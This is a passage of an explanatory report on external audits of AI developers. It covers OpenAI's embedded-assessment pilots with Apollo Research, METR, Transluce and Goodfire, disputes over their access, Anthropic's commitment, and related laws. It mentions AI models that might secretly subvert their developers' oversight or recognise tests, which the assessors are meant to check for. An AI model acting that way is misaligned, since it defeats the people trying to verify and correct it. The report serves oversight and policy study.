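| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system | Much of the information the company provides | The best of current practice, and the proposed baseline |
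| AAL-2 | More non-public information, and risks across the company | Fewer of the company's statements | Near-term goal for the leading companies |
| AAL-3 | The relevant systems, processes and risks, with fewer assumptions | That the company hasn't carried out a sophisticated deception | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough to rule out any deception that would matter | Very little | Not yet feasible |

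Suppose a developer claims that its monitors cover all internal use of a model. At the lowest level, the assessor might read the company's description of the monitors and test one of them. An assessor with more access could compare the monitoring logs with records of computing use and interview the staff who respond to alarms. To reach the highest level, the assessor would also have to be able to detect a second set of servers that the company had left out of the records. Signed reports from chips could eventually help, if the company couldn't tamper with the chips.

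Brundage and colleagues say an auditor may need access to model internals, training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. How much of each depends on the scope of the audit and the level of assurance sought. If some material is too sensitive to share with the whole team, a few auditors could read it on site under a strict non-disclosure agreement, or an AI system could summarise it for them. If they use an AI system, they have to trust that system too.

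They also want audits to cover the whole company. A model can cause harm before anyone outside has access to it, and a good test result for the model doesn't show whether the company would notice a break-in. Each finding should state the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when those conditions change.

To stop companies from seeking out lenient auditors, the proposal includes standard terms of engagement, public disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and the industry. A separate body, modeled on the board that oversees American accounting firms, would audit the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation.

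Several authors work at METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, all of which would gain work from a large auditing industry. This is a reason to scrutinize their estimate of how much auditing is necessary, but it doesn't weaken their more useful point that auditors should state what they took on trust.

### What OpenAI agreed to in November 2026

According to its *strengthening safety with external testing*, OpenAI has given outside testers early versions of its models since GPT-4. The testers used their own methods to assess a particular capability, such as planning laboratory work. Testers of this kind need little from the developer beyond a working copy of the model.

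Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is no longer enough. It points out that the Hugging Face incident arose much earlier in development than the stage at which outsiders usually test a model. Some of the worst risks come from use inside the company, and many depend on monitors and procedures that a tester of the finished model never sees. A finished model is also harder to judge if it recognises tests.

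On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for dispute resolution, talks with employees, conflicts of interest and publication. The terms differ considerably from one organisation to another.

**Apollo Research** has the broadest task, which is to find out whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions. A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims it will assess:

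- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert oversight.
- Strong tests and red-teaming do not draw out subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind subversion.

For the first stage, OpenAI promised Apollo access to selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data and test results, records of changes made during training, monitoring systems, and the behaviour those systems flagged. Apollo can also talk to some researchers and run its own experiments.

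The third claim is the hardest to establish because it requires showing that something never happened. Suppose models had attempted subversion ten times, and Apollo could read a random fifth of the records. The chance that it would miss all ten attempts is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. But if the records Apollo can't read came from a different kind of work, and all ten attempts happened there, Apollo would be certain to miss them. So it matters a great deal whether Apollo or OpenAI chooses the sample.

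METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests may have missed. METR sets its own priorities within that run, and can sample from checkpoints and read the records of training, tests and monitoring. OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to a second test of its monitors. The work will be "less expansive" than METR had proposed, according to a footnote in the announcement reported in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

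**Transluce** will review the tests OpenAI uses to detect faults such as deception and manipulation. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot starting in early December with a handful of models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce's staff can read the models' unedited reasoning, many records of earlier runs, and OpenAI's safety case documents. They can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Both organisations intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027.

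Goodfire studies how models work internally and will use its own platform to monitor and debug training runs. OpenAI, as quoted by Mowshowitz, says the results are primarily for its own researchers. That makes Goodfire's role closer to consulting than to verification, though the company also plans to publish some of what it learns.

### Who decides what the public will read?

Apollo will publish two reports, which will list any questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect what readers can check.

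Apollo can't publish what it learned in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information, which the parties call attestation, or Apollo establishes it independently. For instance, if an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo could look for the gap in the monitoring records. If those records are outside Apollo's scope, it would need OpenAI's confirmation. If OpenAI declines to confirm the information, Apollo may say that OpenAI declined.

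Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI sees the text first and can request removals. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The complete version will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also hears disagreements that executives haven't resolved. The public will see results only for released models, although some of the greatest concerns are about use before release.

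Both arrangements let the assessors describe the restrictions they worked under. This protects readers, who can discount the conclusions if they know what OpenAI refused. It protects them less well when the assessor doesn't know that a document exists and so never asks for it.

### Was this the access OpenAI promised?

In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that independent evaluators would have employee-like access. Transluce says its access "is not comparable" to an employee's.

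The limits on conversation attracted the most criticism. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx argues that employees help assessors find their blind spots. An employee with doubts about a safety claim may also be unwilling to raise them once the company knows about the meeting.

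OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the assessments over time. Its spokeswoman said assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, described the access as deep and said it covers the tools and models that matter most for the claims being assessed.

A more specific dispute followed in early December, when Alex Meinke, who leads research at Apollo, said publicly that OpenAI was not giving the access it had promised, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026). Meinke said OpenAI had interpreted the agreed scope as covering only part of one model's training. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access and was trying to influence ongoing talks. Chen said the evaluators had access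 to the company's largest reinforcement learning run, with transcripts, monitors and contact with staff, and that Apollo could request more.

Neither side has publicly identified a request that OpenAI refused, so outsiders can't tell exactly where the limit lies. But even as Chen describes it, the access doesn't match Apollo's four claims very well. Records of one training run, however complete, can't show what models did when staff used them for ordinary work. They also cover only reinforcement learning, and a model goes through other stages of training before and after it. Nightingale's researchers expect that Apollo may have to report an inconclusive result, as EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) also reports.

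An inconclusive report would at least be honest, and Apollo negotiated the right to publish one. It would be worse if OpenAI or the press described a narrow favourable result as confirmation of all four claims.

Mowshowitz is glad that credible organisations are doing valuable work and that OpenAI let them in voluntarily, but he says the programme doesn't meet Altman's commitment. He also notes that OpenAI connected the programme to the White House Accord without mentioning Altman's earlier, stronger promise.

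### Anthropic's commitment

Anthropic made its commitment first. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that AI companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. In *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, Nolan (2026) reported the accompanying promise of access. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, this access covers the company's offices, systems and internal risk assessments. Evaluators would be free to publish, with limited restrictions for confidentiality and security.

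On paper, this goes well beyond OpenAI's pilots. The access is meant to continue indefinitely, whereas Transluce's ends after six weeks and Apollo's after four months. Evaluators who stay could compare one training run with the next and investigate an incident while the records are fresh. They would also have more time to start thinking like Anthropic's staff, a risk IEEE 1012 warns about. Rotating the evaluators would reduce that risk, but some of their knowledge would be lost.

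METR's autumn review of automated research at Anthropic was considerably deeper than its six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack. But because of Anthropic's redactions, the public still had to take much of METR's reasoning on trust.

METR had tried an assessment across several developers before either company's programme began. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each participant shared its most capable internal models, their unedited reasoning, and information about how it used and monitored the models. METR assessed each company as a whole and plans to repeat the exercise at intervals instead of waiting for a new release. The participants approved which non-public information METR could disclose, so this form of developer control is not unique to OpenAI.

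### Payment, access and dismissals

TÜV SÜD depended on Vale for its fee, but several of the AI assessors have avoided taking fees from the companies they assess. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI pays for the computing power and provides devices and workspace. The METR-led team that investigated the Hugging Face attack also worked without payment from OpenAI.

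Investigators who refuse a company's payment can still depend on it for access. According to Mother Jones, the Hugging Face investigators initially had two days on site, and OpenAI later invited them back twice. Investigators in that position know that the company can stop inviting them. Nothing suggests that METR softened its findings to keep its access, but its financial independence wouldn't have removed the incentive to do so.

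Unpaid work is also hard to expand. A team of six working for four months puts in two years of skilled work to produce one partial assessment of one company. The donors who support AI safety research can't pay for a full audit of every new model. Developers could pay into a common fund that chooses and pays the assessors. The companies would bear the cost without being able to dismiss an assessor who displeased them. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on alternatives to payment by the audited company.

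Another conflict of interest arises when an assessor is negotiating its own sale to the company it assesses, because it can't be independent during those talks. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined. Declining is some evidence that Goodfire values its independence, but a reader would want to know whether a new offer was possible.

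OpenAI's employees have less protection than its assessors. In the autumn the company dismissed three people who worked on safety, who later said they feared it was retreating from its promise on embedded evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators that investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back", according to Boise State Public Radio.

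Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, presents the dismissals as evidence that self-policing is dangerous. Koch helps whistleblowers at AI companies and has worked at one, so he knows the subject well but isn't neutral. The dismissals alone don't show that OpenAI punished anyone for helping outsiders, since companies dismiss people for many reasons. Whatever the reasons, the dismissals could make other employees more cautious with the assessors.

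### What the rules make an assessor establish

A law could require an assessor to check whether a company followed its own safety framework, or whether its system behaves safely. Suppose a framework promises that the company will test each model on 500 harmful requests. An assessor can confirm compliance from the test records. But even if the model gave no harmful responses in those 500 tests, the rule of three puts the upper limit on its harm rate at about 0.6%, at 95% confidence.

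The main rules and proposals differ on this point:

| Rule | Status | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force; duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025 and enforcement in August 2026 | Developers of the most advanced models must test them and reduce serious risks |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, as one way to comply with the Act | Outside tests of the model itself, with exceptions |
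| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Developers must publish a safety framework and follow it |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed; takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Similar duties, with reports of serious incidents within 72 hours |
| California SB 813 | Bill introduced in 2025 | Private bodies would certify developers |
| California AB 1405 | Bill introduced in 2025 | AI auditors would have to register with the state |
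| White House Accord | Voluntary | Independent assessment of companies' safety controls |

The EU's rules come closest to requiring evidence about the system's behaviour. The Code asks developers to have outside assessors test a model unless it is at least as safe as a comparable model or the developer has searched for a qualified assessor and found none. Both exceptions are understandable, but the first depends on showing that the two models are alike in the relevant respects, and the second could become common because few organisations can do this work. The Act also lets the European Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code, so outside assessors don't always need the developer's invitation.

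SB 53 and the RAISE Act rely more on disclosure. A company's safety framework becomes a public commitment, so the state can act if the company ignores it. This gives an assessor a clear standard for judging compliance. But the company writes that standard, so a careless developer with a vague framework could comply while a cautious one with a demanding framework does not.

Under SB 813, as introduced, a certificate from an approved private body would have helped a developer defend itself against lawsuits over harm caused by its system. This would have given developers equally strong reasons to seek certification and to choose the most lenient certifier. The proposal therefore depended on the state's ability to withdraw approval from certifiers that set low standards. AB 1405's register of auditors would let officials find out who had audited a company and receive complaints about the auditors'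 conduct, but it wouldn't make a weak test more informative.

Amodei has proposed a rule that would apply more directly to a model's behaviour. As NDTV Profit describes it, a model that reached a certain level of capability would need evidence of specific safety properties before it could advance or be deployed. The developer would have to supply that evidence, and the model would be delayed while its safety was uncertain. The assessor would then have to deal with rare failures, unrepresentative tests and models that recognise tests. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz notes that Amodei presents his later principles for legislation as a minimum and opposes a broad federal ban on stricter state laws.

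The White House Accord falls somewhere between the two kinds of rule. OpenAI describes its commitment as independent assessment of "our safety controls", according to ITPro. An assessor of controls would test the monitors and the company's response to alarms. That is more informative than checking paperwork, but it would reveal little about what the model would do if the controls failed. The accord is also voluntary, so it gives assessors no power to obtain documents that a company withholds.
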